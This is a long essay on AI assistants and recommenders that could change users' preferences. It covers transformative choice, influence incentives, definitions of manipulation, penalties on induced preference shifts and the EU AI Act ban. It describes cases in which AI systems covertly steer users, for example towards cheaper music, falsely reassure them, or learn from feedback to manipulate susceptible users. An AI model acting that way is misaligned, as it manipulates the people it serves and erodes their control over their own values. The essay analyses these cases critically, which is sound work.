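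Such statistics are less helpful for parenthood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one can't assume that her own chance is a half. Parenthood is so complex that a person may have no idea which of her traits put her in the exceptional group. The assistant could have the same difficulty with jazz, but the user can find out whether she likes it by listening for a few evenings.

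Paul's solution is to choose by *revelatory value*, the value of finding out what a life is like whether or not it turns out well. Villiger says that this idea has won little support, partly because it can't guide someone who must choose between two transformative options. But it suits the jazz case fairly well, because curiosity is a good reason to spend an evening on unfamiliar music, and an assistant can ask her whether she is curious. Curiosity is a much weaker reason to have a child, because the child will also have to live with the result.

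### Being glad either way

One might let the person herself judge whether she is better off. Lawyers and policymakers often evaluate interventions this way. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that this test has no unique answer for transformative choices, because people may be happy with whichever option they choose.

After 20 sessions of jazz, for example, the listener prefers it by 0.3 a session and is glad that the assistant played it. After 20 sessions of her usual genre, she prefers that genre by 0.3 and is glad that the assistant left her alone. Both policies therefore pass a test based on her later approval. Similarly, if she has a child, she will probably think she was right to have one, and if she doesn't, she may well think she was right not to. A company that surveyed its users a year later and found them satisfied would have learned very little about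 whether it had served them well.

The philosopher Pettigrew describes a related worry that Paul and Sunstein raised in an earlier version of their paper. If a nudge leads someone into a transformative experience, she may, like Bob the convert, approve of the nudge afterwards only because the experience changed her values.

Paul and Sunstein suggest that a direct comparison of welfare might break the tie, though they see serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared. The comparison is feasible for jazz if a score of 0.9 means that nine sessions in ten please her. She can then count the pleasing sessions before and after the change, and 15.9 is more than 12. She has no similar unit for comparing a life with children to one without.

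This difficulty also affects the real-time objective, which adds up different selves' scores and so assumes the selves use the same scale. Carroll and colleagues point out that the selves could also exaggerate. If the original Bob knew the convert's scores would outweigh his, he could strengthen his objection from −100 to −1,000, and the convert could raise his own scores in reply.

### Giving every self some weight

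Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that a person whose values may change should treat herself as a collective of different selves with different values. Under his Aggregate Utility Solution, she takes a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves and chooses the option that scores highest on that average. Pettigrew rejects the claims that a person's utilities never really change, that a higher-order ranking of them can settle the choice, and that one of them is the true one. The privileged objective depends on the last of these claims.

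In the jazz case, suppose each of the 20 sessions has its own self, and each self judges the whole plan of switching to jazz by her taste that evening. The first self scores it at −6, the second at −4 and the third at −2. The fourth is indifferent, the fifth and sixth score it at 2 and 4, and the other fourteen score it at 6. The scores total 78, an average of 3.9. The real-time objective gives the same figure because it also weights each evening's taste equally.

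But the listener also has past selves, who all had the first taste and would each score the switch at −6. If they count equally, 13 past evenings are enough to cancel the 78, and she has two years of past evenings. Future evenings beyond the twentieth would shift the balance back towards jazz. So the answer depends almost entirely on the weights. Few people would give much weight to the self who listened to music one evening two years ago. Giving past selves some weight is less strange when the choice is about parenthood. A woman who spent twenty years building a career around not having children may feel that she owes something to the self who made those sacrifices.

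Weighing a person's past and future selves at least makes explicit a choice that an ordinary preference-learning agent makes without anyone noticing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* points out that an assistant that learns only from past preferences gives all the weight to past selves. An agent that also gave weight to future selves could influence which future selves there will be, and so would have some control over the preferences it is supposed to weigh.

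### Wanting to care about something new

Paul and Pettigrew both ask how a person should decide about a future change. Callard thinks that many people are already in the middle of one, such as the student who works to stay awake in a music class. This student can't fully see the value of the music, so it can't be her reason for being there in the ordinary way. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that the student has a special kind of reason, a *proleptic* one. The student knows that her appreciation is defective, feels the need to improve it, and can act rationally on that basis before she grasps what she is after.

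This changes how to read the score of −6. If the listener asked the assistant to help her get into jazz, she already wants to outgrow her first taste, so her dislike of the early sessions shouldn't be decisive. If she only asked for "music", nothing in her request suggests that she finds her taste lacking, and the assistant can't justify those sessions by an aspiration she doesn't have.

Coming to like jazz may also be too small a change to count as aspiration. On a podcast, Callard says that the value a person acquires has to be fairly substantial. Learning to enjoy a saxophone in the background probably isn't enough, though learning to care about music might be. Many changes fall between a new addition to a playlist and a new purpose in life. Bailey (2023) describes someone who would once have recoiled from an afternoon of birdwatching and now goes eagerly. Bailey calls this a change of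 *sensibility*, an emotional orientation that affects how good or bad things appear to a person. Recommendations probably influence changes of this kind most often.

Callard's account fits parenthood better than it fits jazz, and it makes the decision to have a child seem less uninformed. According to Thomason's review of *Aspiration*, Callard thinks that people who become parents typically imagine it, learn about it and watch other people's children while thinking about having their own. Their decision to go ahead is part of a process that started earlier and continues afterwards. An assistant could support that process by, for example, helping someone arrange to look after a friend's baby for a weekend or find parents who will talk frankly about what they gave up. The account is less useful for someone who aspires neither to become a parent nor to remain childless and just wants to know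 what to do.

Second-order preferences are simpler and apply more widely. Franklin and colleagues use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people can endorse or reject their own preferences. Someone may have racist instincts, for instance, and wish she didn't. The dynamic-reward model can't express such a wish directly, because its reward functions score what happens, not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding a way to score those changes.

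With that addition, the switch might be worthwhile by the listener's first taste. Suppose becoming someone who loves jazz is worth *m* to her now. By her first taste, switching then scores −6 + *m*, so she should switch if *m* is greater than 6, the value of ten sessions of her usual genre. If *m* is 2, she would like to become a jazz lover, but not enough to sit through the evenings it takes. Franklin and colleagues warn more generally that a weak preference about one's preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one.

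They also distinguish preferences about how one's preferences change. The woman who is unsure about children might be glad if time with her nieces made her want a child, but furious if she learned that the same wish came from an app that had filled her feed with babies. A total computed from her preferences before or after the change would not reflect this difference.

Franklin and colleagues argue that even the seemingly safer standard of what a person would want after calm reflection with full information relies on a preference about preferences. Some people feel most themselves when they are emotional, and they may not accept that a calmer version of themselves knows better whether they want a child.

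Asking the user about her second-order preferences is still the most practical of these proposals, because the agent doesn't have to compare her different selves on a common scale or predict her later values. But many people have no view about which preferences they want to have. For example, a listener who has never thought about jazz has probably never wondered whether she wants to like it.

### Assistants that hold on to old values

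A person's values may already be changing when she starts to use an assistant. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models what happens if the assistant's picture of her is out of date. V stands for her values, M for the assistant's model of them, and E for the values that would suit her circumstances best. In simplified form,

change in V = α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

change in M = λ × (V − M)

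She moves towards E at rate w as she learns from experience, while the assistant pulls her towards M with strength α. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but it measures how much the assistant influences her. The learning rate λ measures how quickly the assistant detects that she has changed. At λ = 0 the assistant never updates, much as it would under the initial objective.

If E moves at a steady pace, her values end up trailing it by

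lag = (1 + α/λ) / w

Without an assistant (α = 0), and with w at the paper's standard value of 0.05, her values lag 20 time steps behind her circumstances. With α and λ both at 0.1, the lag doubles to 40 steps. Raising the assistant's influence, α, to 0.4 increases the lag to 100 steps, whereas keeping α at 0.1 and quadrupling the learning rate, λ, reduces it to 25. The paper proves that for any fixed learning rate, more influence always worsens the fit in the long run.

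The effect is worst after a sudden change. In simulations, people took much longer to recover when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. They kept using the assistant heavily throughout, because the model assumes that people trust an assistant whose picture of them matches how they see themselves. The two pictures did match, but both were out of date. For example, an assistant might keep planning a new mother's weeks around the career she had, while she is still working out how much of it she wants back.

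The warning applies only if the assistant learns slowly relative to how strongly it influences the user. If λ is large, the extra lag nearly disappears. Faster updating would therefore reduce the lag, but the paper cautions that it could also make the system swing back and forth. For example, after a parent has one bad week with her baby, the assistant might wrongly conclude that she has stopped caring about being a parent. The simulations also mostly give everyone the same learning rates, although real people and assistants differ.

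A more elaborate remedy in the paper weakens the assistant's pull whenever the person's values are far from E. The assistant then needs some idea of where her values ought to be, which brings back the difficulty with the privileged objective. The model also assumes that E moves in a good direction. The paper acknowledges that this can be false, as when a society turns against human rights. It also acknowledges that an assistant that holds people to their earlier values might then protect them, and Bob would have benefited from such an assistant.

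For music, it is hard to say what E would be, since no taste is the correct one for the listener's circumstances. Faster learning wouldn't move her taste toward jazz either. It stops an assistant from holding back a change that has already begun, but in the twenty-session example her taste hasn't begun to change, so an assistant with a perfectly current picture of it would go on playing her usual genre.

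## How to tell help with change from manipulation

An assistant that helps the listener come to like jazz has to influence her, and many people distrust software that tries to change what they want. They might trust it more if the company behind it meant well. Nora Ammann's essay *Risks from causing illegitimate value change* attributes much of the problem to business incentives, because a firm that can steer its users profits from making them easier to predict. Ammann imagines an assistant that gets better at predicting a user by narrowing her tastes until she always asks for a burger and fries.

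In a comment on the essay, Micah Carroll, who led the work on the dynamic-reward model, argues that a wholly benevolent firm would face the same problem. Its designers would have to write down what the agent should achieve over months of use, and nobody knows how to specify which changes in a person are acceptable. They would then train the agent to score well over many steps. Because the agent can affect the user's preferences, it may learn to change them if that is the easiest way to a high score, even though nobody at the firm wanted that. Carroll adds that users needn't become more predictable for this to happen, since the agent could score just as well if they constantly changed their minds, as long as every new preference was easy to satisfy.

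Some influence is only a side effect. A music recommender that picks whatever the user is most likely to click on now may make everyone's listening more alike, even though its training doesn't reward that result.

### When an objective rewards changing the user

In the 2024 paper on the dynamic-reward model, Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with the no-agent baseline. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if, for every best policy,

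P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | best policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | no agent)

Here θₜ is the user's state at step t, including her preferences, and P gives the probability of each way that state could develop.

If the listener in the growing-taste example would never hear jazz without the assistant, the real-time objective creates an influence incentive over 20 sessions. This objective adds up her enjoyment as she feels it, and the best plan is to play only jazz, which changes her taste. With five sessions left, the best plan is her usual genre, so there is no incentive. With exactly seven left, the two plans tie. There is still no incentive by this definition, because one of the best plans doesn't change her taste.

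An influence incentive isn't necessarily bad. Any system that teaches people to enjoy mathematics has one if its score depends on their enjoyment. An agent can also have an incentive to keep someone's preferences from changing. If friends would have won the listener over to jazz, and every best policy prevents this, that counts as influence even though her taste stays the same.

Carroll and colleagues prove that planning far enough ahead can make influence optimal. Their theorem covers a simple case in which the user has only two possible sets of preferences, original and changed. The agent can bring about the change only through one particular action, the change is permanent, and chance plays no part. The agent again maximises the real-time objective. Suppose that

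best long-run average score after the change > best long-run average score without it

Then every best policy changes the user, even for a tiny improvement, provided the agent plans over enough steps. The loss from changing her is limited, while the gain recurs at every later step. If the change loses 0.6 at first and then gains an extra 0.01 per session, the gains make up for the loss after 60 sessions.

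Some preferences are easier to satisfy for reasons that have little to do with the user's welfare. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) mentions that a service may have more content for some tastes than for others, and that people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones. The theorem describes the best policies, which a real system may never find, so it doesn't imply that every system with a long horizon will manipulate its users.

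Shortening the horizon can make things worse. Suppose a trusting user scores an ordinary video at 6 and clickbait at 8. Clickbait disappoints her, and afterwards she scores ordinary videos at 3 and clickbait at 4. A recommender that considers only the next video picks clickbait every time. One that looks two videos ahead prefers an ordinary video followed by clickbait, which totals 14, to clickbait twice, which totals 12. If it replans after each video, it keeps postponing the clickbait and never shows it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

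A longer horizon therefore gives an agent more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from doing so, but it also makes the agent account for the delayed harms of bad influence. No single length is safe for every kind of influence. Companies may also lengthen the effective horizon without meaning to. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a firm can repeatedly retrain and adjust a recommender that optimizes for the short term, keeping whichever version earns the most. This could gradually select for long-term influence even if no version plans ahead.

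### Tests of manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues examine four possible parts of a definition of manipulation: incentive, intent, concealment and harm. An incentive to manipulate isn't enough, since a system may have one without acting on it. It isn't strictly necessary either, because a system could by chance do something manipulative that its training never rewarded. Checking for incentives is still useful, because designers can do it before anyone uses the system.

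Intent is meant to separate systematic behaviour from accidents. Carroll, Chan and colleagues adopt a definition on which a system intends something if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. Intent in this sense doesn't require consciousness, but it is hard to measure. Kenton and others define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently, which suggests one practical test. An auditor could change how simulated users respond to a tactic and see whether the system drops the tactic when it stops working.

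The most popular test for manipulation is concealment. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that influence is persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it, coercion if she knows but doesn't agree, and manipulation only if she is at least partly unaware of it. This leaves open what she has to be unaware of. She may know that an algorithm chose the music but not what it aims for, or know the aim but not the method. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, also object that guilt trips are manipulative even when the victim can see what is happening. That seems right, and it means that disclosing an influence isn't enough to show that it isn't manipulative.

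The philosophers Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. The exploitation condition explains what is wrong with a guilt trip better than concealment does, although their definition requires both. It also allows for emotional appeals that are not manipulative. Carroll, Chan and colleagues doubt that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking are clearly manipulative, even though the pictures give many smokers no new information.

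Harm is the hardest test to apply when preferences change. One definition counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it, but for the listener that depends on whether we judge by her tastes before or after the change. If we ignored harm and treated all intentional influence as manipulation, every system that helps people learn would count as manipulative. Carroll, Chan and colleagues observe that people can consent to influence, for instance by asking a recommender to get them interested in mathematics.

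Ammann judges a change of values by its process instead of its result. On this account, a change is illegitimate if the person couldn't determine it for herself or correct its course, or if something seriously impeded her from doing so. Recommenders can fail this test by arranging people's options or by exploiting whatever is compelling in the moment, regardless of what people value. This seems the best of the tests for slow changes, because it doesn't require anyone to know which taste is better. But it is vague about how much outside influence is too much, since nobody determines her own tastes entirely and the listener's friends also influence her without asking permission.

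A person's ability to commit to a plan can conflict with their ability to change it. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Refusing would respect the plan she chose for herself but stop her from changing it.

### Four cases

Consider four things an assistant might do:

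- **Labelled suggestion.** It offers a jazz track, says that this is outside her usual listening and that people with similar histories often liked it, and lets her decline.
- **Unmarked track.** It puts the same track in her usual playlist without comment.
- **Cheap music.** Over several months, it moves her by small steps towards music that costs the service less in licence fees.
- **Health goal.** It persuades Alice that she needn't worry about her diet, because its training rewarded satisfied users and people who worry less are easier to satisfy.

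| Test | Labelled suggestion | Unmarked track | Cheap music | Health goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence incentive | Only if a taste for jazz raises later scores | Only if a taste for jazz raises later scores | Yes, from lower fees | Yes, from easier satisfaction |
| Intent to influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the behaviour is systematic |
| Concealment | No | The purpose | The purpose and the overall direction | The purpose, though the arguments are open |
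| Exploited weakness | No | Inattention, slightly | Difficulty of noticing gradual change | Wish to stop worrying |
| Harm | A dull session at most | A dull session at most | Perhaps none | Possibly serious |
| Control over the change | Intact | Mostly intact | Impeded | Impeded |

The labelled suggestion is not manipulation on any reasonable view, even though the assistant may have both an incentive and an intention to influence her. She knows enough to refuse, and refusing is easy. This reasoning would not apply to a suggestion that returned every evening until she gave in, because refusing would no longer be easy.

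The unmarked track is a borderline case. She can hear that it is jazz and skip it, but she may not realise that the assistant is trying something out, and the assistant benefits from her habit of letting the playlist run. Calling one track manipulation seems excessive. A setting that allows occasional unfamiliar music would remove most of the doubt, because she would know about the practice in advance without needing a label on every track.

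Steering her towards cheap music is harder to judge by its results, because she may welcome every step and enjoy the new music as much as the old. In von Weizsäcker's theory, each step could even count as an improvement. But she doesn't know where the steps are leading or why, so she has no chance to object. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them, which fits this case. An auditor could test for it by setting all the licence fees equal in a copy of the system. If the sequence of tracks changed, the fees were influencing it.

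In the health case, Alice can read each argument and reply, but the assistant doesn't disclose why it is making them. She presumably assumes that it is trying to help with her health. The arguments might all be true, as in Carroll, Chan and colleagues' example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about recent crashes that really happened. Alice's later satisfaction doesn't excuse the assistant either, since the assistant produced it by changing the standard she judges by.

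The health case would be different if her goal had been a dangerous crash diet. An assistant that explained the danger would also be arguing her out of a health goal, but most people would call that help. The argument is help rather than manipulation if the assistant would still make it when doing so didn't raise its score, and if it describes the risks accurately.

### How much AI systems influence people

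In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested whether advice becomes more influential when an AI ties it to a person's life. They asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. Each participant then discussed the ranking with GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again. The researchers had chosen the companies so that any order was defensible, and had assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings in advance, which it presented as its own judgement.

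For half of the participants, the AI connected its arguments to personal details such as their job, income, age and values. The evidence and the recommended ranking stayed the same. Tailoring the arguments this way raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. It also moved people closer to the AI's ranking, by 1.48 points on average instead of 0.98, where swapping two neighbouring companies counts as 2 points. The researchers separately adapted the AI's style to each participant's personality, but found no reliable effect on rankings.

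Tailoring didn't measurably change any of participants' seven ratings of the AI, which covered qualities such as correctness, trustworthiness and likeability. A company that monitored only user ratings would have missed the influence. Participants noticed the tailoring and reported feeling more influenced, but this awareness didn't prevent the effect, which is a further reason to doubt that disclosure is enough.

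The effect on real investing is less clear. Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to invest in each company. The difference between their ratings of the AI's first and last choices moved in the AI's favour by 27.6 points with tailoring and 27.4 without. Tailoring apparently changed the order of close options without making people keener to buy. Nobody in the experiment reranked the companies without talking to the AI, so some of the 35% might have changed their minds anyway. A choice between three similar stocks is also easy to shift, like the choice of what to play next and unlike deeply held values.

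Earlier results on personalised persuasion are mixed. Rahman and colleagues cite short online debates in which an AI with demographic information about its opponents shifted opinions more than human debaters did. They also cite political messages that worked no better when AI tailored them to voters' profiles, and larger studies in which training, prompting and relevant evidence mattered more than personalisation. In another study they cite, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months. Whether that counts as help depends partly on whether the AI relied on accurate evidence, so we can't tell from the size of an effect whether it was manipulation.

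*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites work by Shen and others, who found that agents pursuing hidden incentives changed people's beliefs in the short term while giving everyday advice. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) warns that the natural conversation and personalisation that make assistants useful also make people more vulnerable to inappropriate influence.

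Carroll and colleagues argue that training a chatbot on people's ratings can reward sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient information, as well as flattery. In 2024, Williams and others showed in simulations that training a chatbot on user feedback could teach it to manipulate users, including by treating susceptible users differently from the rest. The models they tested are now old, but the incentive comes from the feedback, so it would remain in a newer model trained the same way.

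People can also lose some control without anyone steering them. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personalization Paradox*, asked 46 people to write an essay with AI suggestions. For some of them, the AI used only the passages they had highlighted while reading. These writers highlighted more but revised less, and felt less ownership of their essays, partly because highlighting had become a way to give the AI material. Qin and colleagues also cite a study in which nearly half the participants said they had deliberately changed their behaviour on a platform to influence later recommendations. If the listener skips a song she likes because she doesn't want more of the same, the assistant may misjudge her taste.

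### Limits that designers could build in

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose predicting how a recommender would change its users before a company releases it, and penalising changes that nobody has reason to trust. They train a model on past recommendations and choices, then use it to simulate how preferences would develop under a new recommender. The new recommender maximises

E[Σₜ (r(uₜ) + ν₁ × r(u₀) + ν₂ × r(uₜ′))]

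Each r is the value of the item the user chose, judged by a different set of her preferences. Her current preferences are uₜ, her initial ones are u₀, and uₜ′ are those she would have had if a recommender had shown her random items. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the last two count.

The researchers tested the idea on simulated users who partly choose tastes that are convenient, as in the theory of chosen preferences by Bernheim and colleagues. The table shows each recommender's total score, measured by the three sets of preferences, with equal weights in the penalised version.

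| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty kept users much closer to the two reference points but cut engagement by 30%, to below the short-sighted recommender's level. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though a company might consider it large. They designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would gain by shifting preferences, so the results don't show how often this happens with real users.

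Whether the penalty blocks welcome change depends on the reference point. Suppose the assistant could switch the listener to jazz for 20 sessions. She gains 3.9 by her taste at the time and loses 6 by her initial taste. If random recommendations would hardly ever include jazz, the third term is also about −6, for a total of −8.1, so the assistant won't switch. But if the service offered only two genres and the random recommender alternated between them, starting with jazz, her taste for jazz would grow under that recommender too. The third term would then be +2.4 and the total +0.3, which slightly favours the switch. The decision therefore depends on how many other genres are in the catalogue, which is a strange basis for it.

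Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the agent's reason to change preferences without penalising the change itself. They call something *delicate* if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it on purpose, as with a person's political beliefs. The agent gets credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part:

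score of an action = reward it would bring if the user's preferences developed as they would under a default action

They illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, and an ordinary agent would push him into the river. Under the new objective, the agent computes its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long way round. But if he falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

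Suppose the default assumes that the listener's current taste will continue. The assistant gets no credit for making her like jazz more, so it won't put her through dull evenings to change her taste. If a friend gets her to like jazz, the assistant plays it and has no reason to bring back her old taste, which is better than always serving her original preference. But this default still prevents welcome changes that only the assistant could bring about. A tutor built this way, for example, would get no credit for making a student enjoy the subject.

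Removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences doesn't stop it from changing them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method for removing the incentive in a simulation where people become more interested in whatever topics the system shows them. The method reduced preference drift but didn't eliminate it, and accuracy fell only slightly. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if unplanned influence is harmless, which the researchers say is hard to prove.

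Kanwal and Tran would allow influence but limit the amount. They compare expected preferences under the agent's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

The function d measures distance, B is the total budget for influence, and δ is the limit at each step. Suppose θ is the listener's liking for jazz, which would stay at 0.3 without the assistant, and d is the ordinary difference. During the switch to jazz, the gap between θ and 0.3 grows from 0 to 0.6 over the first six sessions and then stays there. The gaps at the start of the 20 sessions add up to 9.9, so if B were smaller than that, it would rule out the full switch.

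The formula has three flaws. Kanwal and Tran introduce δ as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits the total change from the baseline. If δ is 0.1, her liking for jazz can never rise above 0.4, however slowly it grows. Limiting speed would require capping the difference between Δ(t) and Δ(t − 1). The budget also counts a lasting change again at every step, so a taste she keeps for life uses up more of it than a passing craze. And because the formula compares averages, a policy that was equally likely to raise or lower her liking by 0.3 would count as no influence.

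None of this distinguishes welcome change from unwelcome change. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparison with no intervention is inadequate in some cases, such as when someone's existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination. They suggest choosing the baseline to suit the setting. An educational system might have to match the influence of a human tutor, while the comparison for music could be with a knowledgeable friend. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide what a good friend would do.

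They also propose a rule that the agent mustn't, on average, increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This rule is easier to defend because it targets a bad way of changing people rather than change itself. It would stop an assistant from falsely reassuring Alice about her diet but let it warn her about a crash diet. It wouldn't stop the cheap music, which doesn't depend on a false belief about the music itself.

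All three limits require an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. A long trial in which some users get only a plain catalogue would measure the average effect on a group, which is roughly what Kanwal and Tran's formula needs. It wouldn't show how one listener would have developed, since she can't be in both groups. Farquhar and colleagues' method is even harder to check, because it combines the assistant's actual choices with preferences from a world where it chose differently. They note that experiments alone can't identify such an effect beyond a single step, so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

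A company could also ask people directly. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a platform ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, take the answer into account, and later ask whether they approve of any change. A music assistant could ask the listener whether she wants her taste to broaden. Her answer would be a standard that doesn't depend on a hypothetical baseline, though the company may make more money by ignoring it.

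### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A companion rule covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both rules have applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

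The word "purposefully" raises the problem of intent again. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman would look for a planning process in the system itself. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests instead inferring intent from the designers' aims or the product's purpose, or asking whether the effect was foreseeable, as in negligence. Foreseeability seems more workable for a system that learned its tactics in training, because a court wouldn't have to decide what the system was planning.

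The requirement of significant harm makes the ban narrow. It almost certainly doesn't cover the labelled suggestion or the unmarked track, and it probably doesn't cover the cheap music, even though that case involves deliberate and hidden steering. The health case could qualify if the assistant impaired Alice's ability to decide and her health was likely to suffer seriously. Small harms may also add up. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of a platform that keeps people scrolling when they would rather stop. At first they might only miss an evening's laundry, but they might eventually lose years of their lives to scrolling. The Act's recitals mention harms that accumulate over time, but a regulator would still have to show that the system caused them.

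## Whether an agent owes its user exploration

The European ban limits how a company may change its users, but doesn't require it to help them change. A music assistant could play one genre for ten years and comply fully. Whether the company would still have failed the user depends on what it owed her. Any duty would fall on the company rather than the assistant, since nobody can hold software to an obligation.

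"Owing exploration" could mean any of four duties, each more demanding than the one before:

1. Not to obstruct change. If the listener starts asking for jazz, the assistant plays it and doesn't steer her back.
2. To disclose narrowing. The assistant tells her that nearly everything it plays comes from one genre, and that it picked this music because of her history.
3. To offer unfamiliar options. It suggests jazz from time to time, and she can decline.
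4. To press them. It keeps suggesting jazz after she has declined, or plays it without asking.

### The argument from welfare

The simplest argument is that exploration makes users better off:

1. Trying unfamiliar options benefits users on average.
2. Left to themselves, users try too few.
3. An agent that can benefit its user at little cost to her ought to do so.

The first premise is true of the listener under modest assumptions. If five trials are enough to tell whether jazz suits her and she has 100 sessions ahead, the trials benefit her on average as long as the chance that it suits her is above about 5%. But at the 30% chance used earlier, 70 listeners in 100 sit through dull evenings for nothing, and the other 30 listeners' gains don't help them. The average still describes the prospects of a listener who has never heard jazz, since nobody knows beforehand which group she belongs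 to, but not those of a listener who already knows from elsewhere that she dislikes it. Unrequested trials would waste several of that listener's evenings, whereas an offer would take her only a few seconds to decline.

The second premise conflicts with an old argument for leaving people alone, which Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, finds in Mill and Hayek. They held that people know far more about their own lives than any outsider does. Sunstein accepts this as a general rule, but points out that choosing also involves predicting one's future feelings, which people may get wrong. In one of his cases, a car buyer turns down a $75 package with a rear-view camera, perhaps without realising how much she would like having one. Similarly, the listener knows best how she feels about her usual genre, but she can only guess whether she would like jazz, and a service with records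 of many similar listeners may guess better.

Sunstein argues that regulators should presume in favour of people's choices about their own lives when those choices are well informed and fairly free of bias, though evidence about welfare could override this presumption. By this standard, the listener's avoidance of jazz deserves less deference than her love of her usual genre, because she knows less about jazz. But the assistant can inform her about jazz without overruling her.

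The case for pressing a user to explore is strongest when she is short-sighted. A listener who compares only one evening of jazz with one evening of her usual genre will decline every suggestion to try jazz, even when the long-term benefit would be many times greater than the loss of one evening's enjoyment. The assistant can point out that she has a hundred evenings ahead to enjoy jazz if she comes to like it. If she still declines, pressing again might help, or it might annoy her so much that she turns suggestions off. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) cites research on reactance, a negative response to perceived threats to one's autonomy, which researchers have also found when people interact with AI.

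Suppose her refusal lowers the chance that jazz suits her to 10%. Five trials would then gain her 1.65 points on average. If another push has a 20% chance of persuading her, it is worth 0.33 points. If all future suggestions are worth 10 points to her, the push does more harm than good when it carries more than a 3.3% risk that she switches them off.

The welfare argument therefore supports offering the listener new music but rarely supports pressing it on her. Oddly, it gives less support to the weakest duty, which is not to hinder changes in her taste. If her taste were drifting towards music that would please her only half the time, an assistant concerned solely with her welfare would have a reason to hold her back.

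### The argument from freedom

Many people would object to that, because they think a person should be free to change her tastes even when the change won't make her happier. Ammann, who judges value change by its process, argues that obstructing legitimate change can wrong someone. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a claim to determine their own values, which includes revising them.
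2. To revise their values, they have to notice things that their present values give them no reason to look for.
3. An agent that optimises for a fixed picture of someone's values keeps such things out of her sight.
4. Such an agent therefore interferes with something she has a claim to.

Ammann supports the first premise with John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", arguing that people who had to design a society without knowing their own place in it would want everyone to be able to revise their values. Ammann also draws on Mill to argue that people should protect their ability to change their minds, because they have often been wrong about what is valuable.

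Few people can say which of their values are deepest, and someone who can't needs room to find out. This counts against an objection a critic could raise, that a person doesn't want to lose her deepest values and that only her views about how to realise them should change. On the critic's view, the listener has always valued enjoyment, and jazz is just another way to get it.

Ammann supports the second and third premises with the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of what happens when people turn a value into an explicit measure. They pay more attention to whatever the measure captures and less to the rest. For example, students who aim for grades may lose sight of curiosity. An AI system pursues such measures more efficiently than a person would, and in more parts of life. Ammann imagines a man, George, who asks an assistant for a new hobby and gets only suggestions that fit the values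 he already has.

The third premise is the easiest to attack, because the assistant doesn't stop the listener from looking for jazz whenever she likes. She has lost no freedom if freedom means the absence of restrictions, but she may have lost some if it means self-determination, because she can't correct a narrowing she doesn't know about. This makes disclosure important, and disclosure can also teach people about themselves. *Recommended Selves* (2026) discusses a user called House, who understood herself better after realising that a recommender had classed her with a particular group. The paper suggests that a conversational recommender could offer to describe what similar users are like.

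Mill's *On Liberty* supports both sides of this question. It is often quoted in favour of "experiments in living", and Mill allowed others to reason with a person, persuade her and even entreat her, but he held that her own good never justifies compelling her. He would presumably let a friend argue that she should try jazz, but an assistant that just plays it has given her no reasons to listen.

Mill also valued varied lives because people learn from one another's examples. A service that introduced all its users to the same new genre would broaden each person's experience but leave them fewer different examples to learn from. Exploration serves Mill's purpose only if users explore in different directions.

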